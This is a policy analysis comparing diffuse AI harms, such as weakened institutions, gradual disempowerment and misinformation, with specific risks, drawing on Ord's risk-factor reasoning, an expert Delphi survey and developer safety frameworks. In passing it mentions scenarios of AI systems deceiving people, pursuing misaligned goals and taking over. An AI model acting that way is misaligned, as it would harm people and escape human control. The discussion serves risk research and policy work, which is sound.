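| Fall in total if one smaller risk disappears | 0.97 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

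In the middle column, weak institutions matter about as much as the largest specific risk would if institutions were strong, and more than either of the smaller risks does now. In the last column, they matter less than half as much as either smaller risk. The ranking therefore depends on how much weak institutions raise the other risks, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

The contributions also overlap. In the middle column, the separate reductions from restoring institutions and from removing each of the three risks add up to 7.7 points, although total risk is only 5.89. Ord points out that contributions don't have to add up to the whole, because eliminating one factor or risk changes how much eliminating the next would reduce the total. The overlap therefore leads to double counting only if someone adds the contributions together.

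Ord's own guesses show how large a risk factor could be. He puts total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6 and thinks that eliminating war between great powers would remove about a tenth of it, or 1.7 percentage points. He guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 point as a risk factor, compared with about 0.1 points as a direct cause. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that the estimates in his book are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. The larger contribution in the table, 1.94, is about five times the smaller, 0.39, so estimates that rough might not be precise enough to distinguish them.

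Ord is sceptical of arguments that rely on two rare disasters happening together. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would multiply a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction from a natural pandemic by ten. That adds less than 0.005 percentage points to total risk. He finds it more plausible that the ordinary strain climate change puts on governments raises the largest risks by about a tenth. Raising a 10 percent risk to 11 percent adds a whole percentage point, over two hundred times as much. Diffuse AI harms resemble this ordinary strain. Each may be mild, but if they are nearly certain and affect the largest risks, they could matter more than a rare combination of disasters.

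*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the distinction means much. It argues that if weak institutions make catastrophe more likely, then learning that a catastrophe had happened would also make weak institutions more likely, so the probabilities are symmetrical. It adds that something like climate change can be both a risk and a risk factor.

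Both points are correct, but Ord's measure can guide decisions only if it describes what would happen if someone lowered the factor. Weak institutions and catastrophe might go together because wars cause both, in which case repairing courts would leave the risk as it was. Anyone who uses the measure therefore needs evidence about causes, beyond a finding that weak states suffer more disasters.

The measure leaves out all harm that stops short of existential catastrophe, such as unfair trials and lost careers. An analyst can include more of it by defining X as something less extreme, such as any event that kills a million people. Anyone who thinks gradual disempowerment could itself be an existential catastrophe has to add it to the list as a fourth risk, because counting only its effect on the other three would miss part of the danger.

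### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, help to explain how weak institutions could raise so many risks at once. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. They use "resilience" more narrowly than Kasirzadeh does, for humanity's ability to survive and rebuild after most of the damage is done. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

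p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it finally gets past resilience.

If each of these is 10 percent, the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Weak institutions could raise all three by making inspectors more likely to overlook a dangerous laboratory, the public more likely to ignore advice during the outbreak, and survivors less able to organise food supplies. These effects multiply, so raising each chance from 10 percent to 11.4 percent increases the risk of extinction by about half, while raising each to 10.3 percent increases it by about a tenth. The gap between 11.4 and 10.3 percent is the whole difference between the last two columns of the earlier table, and nobody can measure the effect of public distrust on disease control that precisely.

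Multiplying across layers increases the total risk most if weak institutions affect every layer, which they may not. Isolated communities and submarine crews might survive a pandemic regardless of how well the courts work. If weak institutions affect only prevention and response, the chance of failure at each of those two layers has to rise to about 12.2 percent for the total risk to rise by half.

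Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify risks by how they get through each layer. Diffuse harms mostly get past prevention in two ways. In a "latent" risk, many people cause damage without knowing it, as they did for decades with asbestos. In a "commons" risk, they know about the damage but fail to coordinate. Both kinds can cascade through many moderate steps, which usually gives people more chances to respond. But people may miss those chances if the harm doesn't look dangerous or if it reduces the trust they need to cooperate. A "capability" risk gets through the last layer when society permanently loses an ability it needs, such as adapting, and dies out perhaps hundreds or thousands of years later.

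A diffuse harm can therefore both threaten humanity directly and weaken its defences against other threats. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate how one disaster can disable a defence against another with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion kept them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Diffuse harm might disable safeguards in the same way, though more slowly and without an attack to alert anyone.

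Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget across all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. Halving c, g or e always halves the total chance of extinction, so planners should look for the one they can halve most often for the money. With a large asteroid, for example, little can keep the damage local after impact, so money should go to deflecting it and to securing food. But they don't say how to divide a budget between different risks, and they consider only extinction, so their model leaves out outcomes where humanity survives but is permanently powerless.

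### Where extra money would do most good

To divide a budget between risks, a funder has to estimate what more money would achieve for each one. Ord starts from three criteria, which others in effective altruism also use. Scale is the amount of risk that would disappear if the whole problem were solved, tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources it already receives. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of the benefit per unit of money.

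Suppose the world spends $50 million a year on one of the smaller specific risks in the middle column, and doubling the spending would remove a tenth of that risk, lowering total risk by 0.14 points. Suppose it also spends $20 billion a year on courts, public broadcasting and civic education, and doubling that spending would remove a fifth of the damage from weak institutions, lowering total risk by 0.39 points. Weak institutions are the larger and more tractable problem in this example, yet each extra million dollars reduces total risk nearly 150 times as much when spent on the specific risk.

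The result depends heavily on how one defines the problem. If only 50 million of that money goes to work on how AI affects institutions, and doubling this amount would remove 2 percent of the damage, then the specific risk is less than four times as good a use of money. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* recommends looking for a neglected niche of this kind. It notes that thousands of people already work on preventing war and that progress seems very difficult, but it finds a shortage of experts who understand both geopolitics and the risks from advanced AI. It gives only a loose estimate of scale, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 percent.

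Ord calls his own idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation". Almost anything that most people value, such as better education, could reduce existential risk a little. He worries that people who care about existential risk will use this to justify general work on popular causes and will neglect problems where they could achieve much more. The general work may achieve little because the factor is small, or because so many things affect it that one person makes hardly any difference. But he also thinks that without the concept, people who study existential risk focus too much on separate dangers and miss what those dangers have in common.

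Diffuse harms may also be harder to reduce because no one can stop them at the source without giving up something useful. Chin observes that gradual loss of control starts with AI that can do many kinds of work, which people mostly want. Most remedies therefore have to come later, in how society uses AI and provides for people who lose their jobs. To help prevent a biological attack, a developer can also remove a dangerous ability from a model before releasing it. One company can decide to do that, but protecting workers or courts takes many decisions by people with different interests.

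Calculations that assess one risk at a time leave out two advantages of broad measures. These measures can help against many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, and they are often worth having even if no catastrophe ever threatens. For example, a country benefits from honest courts and spare hospital capacity every year. Governments therefore have reasons besides preventing catastrophe to fund broad measures, while a foundation with a small budget can usually do more by funding work that governments overlook.

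Bales tentatively suggests two priorities for reducing the risk of a polycrisis: preventing extreme concentration of power, and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate about its problems. The first seems easier to turn into specific measures, such as rules about who may command automated weapons. The second is so broad that Ord's warning would apply until a funder chose a small part of it.

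Research may be a better investment than either kind of programme when the ranking is close. Suppose a foundation can fund only one programme. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would lower total risk by 0.12 points. Work on institutions would undo a tenth of their weakening, which would lower total risk by 0.19 points if weak institutions raise each risk by half, but by only 0.04 points if they raise each risk by a tenth. If the two cases are equally likely, screening is very slightly better on average.

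A study that showed which case was true would let the foundation choose the better programme. The foundation would then lower risk by nearly 0.16 points on average, about 30 percent more than with screening alone. The study would be worth more than a fifth of the budget, assuming that smaller programmes achieve proportionally less. But if screening lowered risk by 0.25 points, the study would be worth nothing, because no finding would change the foundation's decision. No real study would be this conclusive, so these figures are upper limits.

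### Can anyone test a diffuse threat model?

Almost any observation can seem to fit a diffuse threat model. Rising and falling wages could both fit Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, and a long period of calm could fit Vredenburgh's account of tipping points. An organisation working on such a harm could spend money for decades without finding out whether it had achieved anything.

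Specific risks allow better tests. Researchers can give two groups of volunteers a laboratory task, let one group use an AI model, and compare how far each gets. A developer can then commit to stronger safeguards if the model helps more than a set amount, and outsiders can judge whether the developer kept its word. This accountability is a good reason to favour specific risks when other considerations are balanced.

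However, these tests cover only some of the steps. An experiment with volunteers doesn't show that anyone would release a pathogen or that the outbreak would kill millions. Years without a disaster don't show that safety work succeeded, either. If the annual risk is 1 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance of ten years without a disaster even if safety work does nothing. Even some widely discussed sudden risks lack a detailed pathway. Chin notes that people who argue that superintelligent AI could take over typically don't spell out the physical steps to catastrophe, and instead treat disaster as the default outcome of building such a system.

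Researchers can test steps in models of diffuse harm too, for instance by comparing how fast regions recover from disasters. The objection is strongest against people who won't say in advance what would count against their theory. Someone who expects AI to weaken public institutions could name the regions where recovery should slow down by 2030, and by how much. If recovery didn't slow as predicted, funders would have a reason to spend less on that theory. Whether the harm would be permanent is just as hard to test for a sudden takeover as for a gradual loss of control.

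Funding only the risks people can specify would sometimes miss the most serious danger. Nuclear weapons had existed for almost four decades before researchers proposed in the early 1980s that soot from burning cities could darken and cool the planet. Ord says fallout had been the main worry until then, but that even the arsenals at the height of the Cold War couldn't have caused extinction that way. Planners who funded only known pathways would have built fallout shelters and ignored food supplies. Limiting the number of warheads would have reduced both dangers, even before anyone had described the second.

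The same case leads Ord to give climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the century, mostly because of mechanisms that may not have been discovered yet. This reasonably avoids treating an unexplained risk as zero. But people remember nuclear winter because researchers found a mechanism, and nobody keeps a list of vague fears that came to nothing. The same reasoning could justify assigning a small probability of catastrophe to almost any large social change, with no obvious way to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

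A vague danger can also become specific, as happened with the ozone layer. Millions of refrigerators and air conditioners damaged it, though no single appliance mattered. In 1974, scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in many of these appliances, might destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out such chemicals. The harm was still diffuse, but governments now knew which substances to limit and could check whether production had fallen.

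Early money for a vague threat is often best spent on working out more specifically how it could cause harm. A funder could support several small projects that each look for a measurable step in that process, and end those that have found nothing after a few years. This would limit work on threats that aren't real, but it would also abandon some real dangers that are hard to measure. That is a reason to keep paying for protections that don't depend on a particular pathway, such as spare hospital capacity.

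### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of research on existential risk often argue that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether this happens among the public. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

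Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines distract people from everyday problems, at least in the short term. But the distinction between immediate and existential harms doesn't fully match the one between diffuse harms and specific risks, because some immediate harms, such as a biased hiring program, are quite specific, and Kasirzadeh's scenario is both diffuse and existential.

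Survey participants could also worry about every harm at once, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. To find out whether existential risk crowds out work on other harms in those institutions, researchers would have to follow grants and legislation over several years and see whether a rise in spending on one kind of harm came at the expense of the other.

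## How do risk researchers rank diffuse harms?

The most detailed ranking so far comes from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate diffuse harms and specific risks on the same scale. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, which researchers had distilled from 74 earlier frameworks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. About 45 percent worked at universities, 5 percent in government and 4 percent at companies developing the most advanced AI.

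In September 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how much harm they expected each risk to cause by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The experts could revise their answers in further rounds in October and November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three.

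### Which risks came out highest?

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (more than 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars of loss or comparable intangible damage). The study reports these five risks as the most severe:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
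| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether through misuse, accident or an AI pursuing the wrong goals. These two are the closest to specific risks. Power centralization and false information are mostly diffuse.

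Competitive dynamics, the race between companies or states to develop AI, is diffuse too, but it is more a cause of harm than a harm itself. The study's co-author Peter Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

Diffuse harms therefore rank close to weapons in this study. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the first four risks could easily change with a different panel. The intervals show only how much the averages might vary between panels of similar experts, so even a narrow interval wouldn't mean the experts were right.

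The table ranks risks by mean severity, which can hide large differences in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose experts give one risk a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm, 30 percent each for severe and substantial harm, and 20 percent for minor harm. They give another risk 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent for the same levels. Both have a mean severity of 3.5, but the first is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. This mean treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from negligible to minor.

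This way of scoring raises the rank of false information. AI misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, has about a 17 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and inadequate regulation about 14 percent. Both percentages are higher than the one for false information, yet neither risk is among the five most severe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* wrongly says the five stand out for their higher probabilities. It also presents the one-in-five figure as the chance of harm that could kill millions, although a purely financial loss would count as well.

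The figures can't be added into a total risk, because one disaster could fall under several headings. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they always happened together, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

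Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and people may choose to study a risk because it worries them, which could inflate the ratings. A separate question partly avoids this problem by asking all the experts to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1 percent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6 percent.

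If each expert had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have had 12.5 percent, and even the most popular one had only about twice that. The experts worry about diffuse harms, but they don't agree on which danger should come first.

### Do diffuse harms resist mitigation?

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks still have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and weapons are each at 12 percent. The other three are diffuse: environmental harm (12 percent), power centralization (11 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). One might conclude that safeguards work against specific risks but not against diffuse ones.

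The size of the reductions gives this idea only weak support:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Reduction as a share of the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

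Power centralization falls a little less than weapons, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Competitive dynamics falls the most, even though it is diffuse. Environmental harm and inequality seem to resemble power centralization. Saeri and colleagues list the risks with the largest reductions, and the smallest reduction on that list is 8 percentage points. If environmental harm fell by no more than that, its risk started at 20 percent or less and fell by at most about two-fifths.

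Environmental harm also had the fewest raters, at 34. If one of them had answered 0 percent instead of 70, the average would have dropped from 12 to 10 percent.

Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between several explanations for the different reductions. Experts may think some risks are easier to reduce, or know that work on them is already under way. A high risk also has more room to fall. Comparing proportional reductions, as in the table, partly corrects for this last effect, but it doesn't show what any particular policy would achieve. Nobody asked the experts which measures would work or what they would cost.

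Many of the experts seem to have taken a similar amount off each answer, so they may not have thought about each risk's remedies separately. Mean severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for all 24 risks, a narrow range for problems as different as discrimination and biological weapons. One panellist noticed a reduction of about 5 percentage points and wondered how much of it came from a bias towards round numbers.

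Averaging also explains why even the lowest risk stayed at 5 percent or more. If nine experts say 1 percent and the tenth says 41 percent, the average is 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a high average doesn't mean most of them thought catastrophe was likely.

The instructions didn't specify the mitigations, because the researchers worried that details such as a spending figure would influence the answers, so experts could imagine quite different policies. One who rated power centralization assumed that pragmatic mitigations would be about safety rather than competition, and added that antitrust cases move slowly. Another, who rated competitive dynamics, thought AI companies could slow the race fairly easily by setting up a jointly owned insurer that enforced minimum standards. If the first expert had imagined breaking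 up large companies, power centralization might have fallen further.

The experts' answers therefore show at most that diffuse harms are hard to reduce with the policies the experts had in mind. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that problems such as the replacement of human labour may need competition policy and worker protections as well as safeguards on AI models. Retraining programmes and higher taxes on AI profits could reduce the harm to people whom a model replaces, even though they wouldn't make the model safer.

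It is also hard to decide who should act. The experts gave the main responsibility for nearly all 24 risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. One panellist objected that we don't hold solar-cell makers responsible for lost coal-mining jobs, and that call-centre operators, not chatbot makers, should protect call-centre workers. But an operator that keeps its staff may lose business to one that doesn't, which leaves much of the work to governments. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker rules, so governments and developers could both fail in their responsibilities.

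### What were the experts counting?

The panellists' written comments suggest that they imagined very different kinds of catastrophe. An expert on inequality pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year are out of work for a year, together they lose $100 billion. That loss reaches the threshold for catastrophe even if they all find better jobs afterwards and society as a whole does well.

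The power centralization category was just as broad. One panellist cited the ten largest companies' growing share of the American stock market. Another thought of dominant AI companies driving new ones out of business, and counted the investors' losses as severe harm. Neither example is close to a permanent dictatorship. The 18 percent figure covers the whole category, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a small group will seize power for good.

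Some experts also added up losses over time. One, commenting on fraud, treated 20 billion dollars a year as catastrophic, presumably because that adds up to 100 billion over five years. This seems a fair reading of a question about harm over five years, but it lets diffuse harms qualify as catastrophic much more easily.

It was also unclear how much of the harm had to come from AI. Slattery (2026) announced the study in the Effective Altruism Forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, where Vasco Grilo asked in a comment how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and people might simply associate AI with them because it is becoming part of almost everything.

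The panellists' comments show that he had reason to ask. One argued that cyberattacks already do more damage each year than the threshold for catastrophe. Another, writing about the loss of a shared reality, cited the costs of trade wars and the war in Ukraine, which had many causes besides AI. A third asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without AI. The researchers selected three to five comments on each risk, partly to reflect views that several experts held, but they don't say how many experts reasoned this way.

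Suppose fraud would cost the world 500 billion dollars over five years without AI and 550 billion with it. The total is far above the threshold, but AI is responsible for only 50 billion. That amount falls into a gap in the study's scale, between severe losses, which end at 10 billion dollars, and catastrophic ones, which begin at 100 billion.

Counting only what AI adds would probably change the ranking as well as the figures. Inequality, pollution and false information were all serious problems before AI, so their figures could fall a lot, as could the figure for cyberattacks. The figure for AI misalignment should hardly change, because misalignment can't happen without AI. Researchers could test this by asking half of a new panel to estimate total harm and the other half to estimate harm in the same world with AI frozen at its present abilities. The difference would show how much harm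 the experts attribute to further progress in AI.

These doubts also affect what governments should do with the results. MIT's summary says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. Saeri and colleagues cite dam safety guidelines to support this. Engineers can inspect a dam and work out how many people live below it, whereas the 10 percent here is an average of personal judgements about very different outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that small changes in their scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line. Their findings are good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, but much weaker evidence that a given risk is above or below 10 percent.

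### Slow harms and a five-year limit

Some features of the study, most obviously its deadline of September 2030, make diffuse harms look less important than they may be. The country whose courts and newspapers decline over twenty years would be only a quarter of the way through that decline by the deadline. If the damage became irreversible in 2040, an expert who foresaw all of it could still correctly give a low chance of catastrophe by 2030.

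One panellist chose the loss of human agency as a top concern because they thought people would neglect it over the next five years, even though that might be the only period in which the worst outcomes could be prevented. Saeri and colleagues sensibly chose five years because experts can judge the near future from current trends. But ranking risks by when harm arrives can produce a very different order from ranking them by when people need to act.

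Overreliance on AI ranked very differently depending on the question, coming twentieth for severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. A panellist who chose it said it develops silently, reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. Someone could hold that view and still expect little harm by 2030, which may explain the difference. Saeri and colleagues offer other explanations, including that people may worry more about well-known risks outside their own field.

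The study's questionnaire also covered each risk separately, so it couldn't measure the interactions that Bales considers essential. Some experts thought about combinations anyway. One imagined a few AI companies gathering most people's data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. The experts had no place on the questionnaire to say how much worse such risks would be together.

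Experts had to decide for themselves whether an underlying problem's score should include the disasters it makes more likely. One gave inadequate regulation a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe products; the average was about 14 percent. Another gave competitive dynamics a higher score after deciding that they could be an underlying cause of quite severe disasters. An expert who counted only direct harm would have given both problems much lower scores, even if they agreed about how likely those disasters were.

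This makes it hard to compare diffuse risks with one another, let alone with weapons. Treating a harm as a risk factor would have kept the experts consistent, because they would have had to estimate how much the total risk would fall if regulation improved. Instead, competitive dynamics may rank high because people think of consequences when they read the name, while the experts may give less weight to the wars and epidemics that the loss of a shared reality could make worse.

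### Why do forecasters give much lower figures?

The panel's estimates are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is more than 60 times the top of that range, even though it covers only one of 24 risks.

Much of the gap exists because the tournaments set a threshold of 800 million deaths and did not count financial losses. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event three times less likely, an event that kills 800 million people is about 24 times less likely than one that kills a million, which would reduce 21.5 percent to 0.9 percent. If, in addition, only a fifth of the catastrophes the panel had in mind involved mass deaths, the figure would be less than 0.2 percent, well within the tournaments' range.

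Both assumptions are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a tenfold increase in deaths made an event only twice as likely to be avoided, the definition would explain much less. Still, the example shows that the panel and the forecasters might disagree far less than their figures suggest.

Specialists and forecasters disagree even when they answer the same question, so definitions can't explain all of their disagreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, AI specialists gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave about 2 percent. The specialists may have understood the technology better, or people who expect disaster may be more likely to become AI specialists. Nobody can yet check which group was right.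 Sceptics may also have changed their minds since 2022.

Self-selection could have had a similar effect on the Delphi panel, because people who think AI is harmless had little reason to spend three rounds rating its dangers. The researchers invited 826 people by email or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form.

Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars of damage. For financial loss, this question is a closer match to the panel's than the tournaments are, but its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since a forecast of 3 percent would count as consistent with the panel's 21.5 percent. A government might reasonably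 respond differently to the two.

### Other rankings since 2021

Researchers who set a higher bar for catastrophe have also taken diffuse harms seriously. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it.

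One scenario in the survey was Christiano's "whimper", in which people gradually lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals. Others were a single superintelligent system taking over, many AI systems seizing influence together, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. On average, respondents considered these roughly equally likely, because individual researchers often favoured particular scenarios but disagreed about which. Most weren't very confident in their views.

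That result ranks the whimper alongside takeover and misuse, but it doesn't show how likely any of them is. Someone who thinks AI has a 6 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the whimper accounts for a sixth of that risk, puts the chance of a catastrophic whimper at 1 percent. Someone who gives the whimper the same share but puts the total at 0.6 percent should worry about it a tenth as much. The survey is also five years old and predates ChatGPT.

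AI researchers in general seem more worried about diffuse harms than about takeover. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked about possible scenarios, 86 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 percent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73 percent both for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using it to control people, and 71 percent for worsening inequality.

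These researchers may be extremely concerned about false information because it is already a problem, which doesn't mean they consider it the most likely cause of human extinction. The Delphi panel similarly put false information among its five most severe risks but gave it a lower chance of catastrophe than the other four. Together, the surveys suggest that experts see it as a widespread and serious harm but are less convinced that it would lead to catastrophe by itself.

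The choice of categories can have an even larger effect. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025*, more than 900 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" near the bottom, although AI can now produce misinformation cheaply. In the ten-year ranking, adverse outcomes of AI came sixth. A government could conclude that it had to act at once or that it could wait, depending on whether it looked at the two-year entry for misinformation or the one for AI.

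Organisations that advise people on where to work or donate also consider how much difference an extra person could make. 80,000 Hours has long ranked power-seeking AI at the top of its list of problems. In 2025, it published profiles of gradual disempowerment and of people using AI to seize power. It therefore treats some diffuse harms as possible existential threats in their own right, but does not give the same priority to every social problem that AI makes worse.

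Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses both specific and diffuse dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He groups them into AI systems that act against people's wishes, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. Within misuse for destruction, he is most worried about biology. He also repeats his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He gives no common scale for comparing a biological attack with those job losses, so a reader who accepts all five dangers still has to decide how to divide a budget among them.

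## Which harms do laboratories and laws treat as catastrophic?

Anthropic's safety policy covers only some of the dangers that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. As The Irish Times (2026) reports, an essay by Amodei warned of sweeping job losses and a concentration of economic power, yet no level of unemployment or inequality would trigger a safeguard under the policy. The policy is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. California, New York and the European Union have also passed laws on how large developers must manage severe risks. Companies and lawmakers must first decide which harms each framework or law will cover, and that decision often determines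 how diffuse harms are treated before anyone has measured them.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "high" threshold in any of them, the framework bars OpenAI from releasing it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

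Under OpenAI's framework, a capability belongs on this list only if its risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the criteria may change. They are still the clearest published test of which risks a developer considers its responsibility. Someone might propose adding the erosion of public trust, meaning that AI leaves people unwilling to believe health officials, courts and newspapers.

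OpenAI's **plausibility** criterion requires a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible, but the pathway doesn't have to be likely. Such a pathway is easy to identify here. For example, people who distrust health officials could refuse a vaccine during a pandemic, and more of them would die.

**Measurable.** Eroded trust fails this criterion for now. OpenAI requires tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm, not measurements of the harm itself. For biological weapons, it tests whether a model can help at five stages, from the first idea to releasing the weapon. For eroded trust, there is at best a partial test. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far AI shifts people's opinions, but the same skill could lead people back to reliable sources. The damage a model does to trust also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and what else they read.

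A harm counts as **severe** if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Mass vaccine refusal could qualify. If a country's citizens stopped believing any court verdict, that would qualify only if someone could express the loss as casualties or economic damage.

To count as **net new**, an outcome must be one that people couldn't have brought about with earlier tools, such as those of 2021. Societies lost trust in their institutions long before then, but OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or for that cost. For example, ten million 14-minute conversations would cost a campaign about $47 million with human canvassers paid $20 an hour, but only $200,000 if AI costs 2 cents per conversation. Cheap mass persuasion could qualify on this reading, just as OpenAI's cybersecurity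 category includes scaling up familiar kinds of attack.

**Instantaneous or irremediable.** A slow harm can meet this criterion if no feasible remedy exists. The criterion is reasonable because developers have less need to prepare in advance for a harm that people can notice and repair after it starts. Loss of trust probably doesn't meet it, because trust can recover. However, people whom AI has persuaded to distrust every correction might not want the repair, in which case the remedy would do little good.

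A permanent form of gradual disempowerment would pass this last test, but anyone making that case would have to show in advance that it was permanent. OpenAI required less proof when it added AI self-improvement, describing the risk as "potentially irremediable" and its harmful consequences as hard to predict. Self-improvement is a risk factor in Ord's sense, because faster AI research kills nobody directly but could create new dangers faster than a company could detect and control them.

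That is a sensible reason to track self-improvement, and it would also justify tracking lost trust if Bales is right that losing trust weakens society's response to almost everything else. The main difference is that OpenAI can test for self-improvement in-house. Its "high" threshold is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The requirement that a risk be measurable therefore seems to exclude more of the diffuse harms than the requirement that damage be sudden or irreparable. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz says one of his fundamental disagreements with OpenAI's approach is that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

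### How persuasion left the list and came back

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI stopped evaluating its models for persuasion in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model rated above "medium" (Fortune, 2025), so a higher persuasion rating could have blocked a release.

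OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, and that many of the problems it raises need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would handle them through its published rules for how models should behave (the Model Spec), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported work on labelling where digital content comes from.

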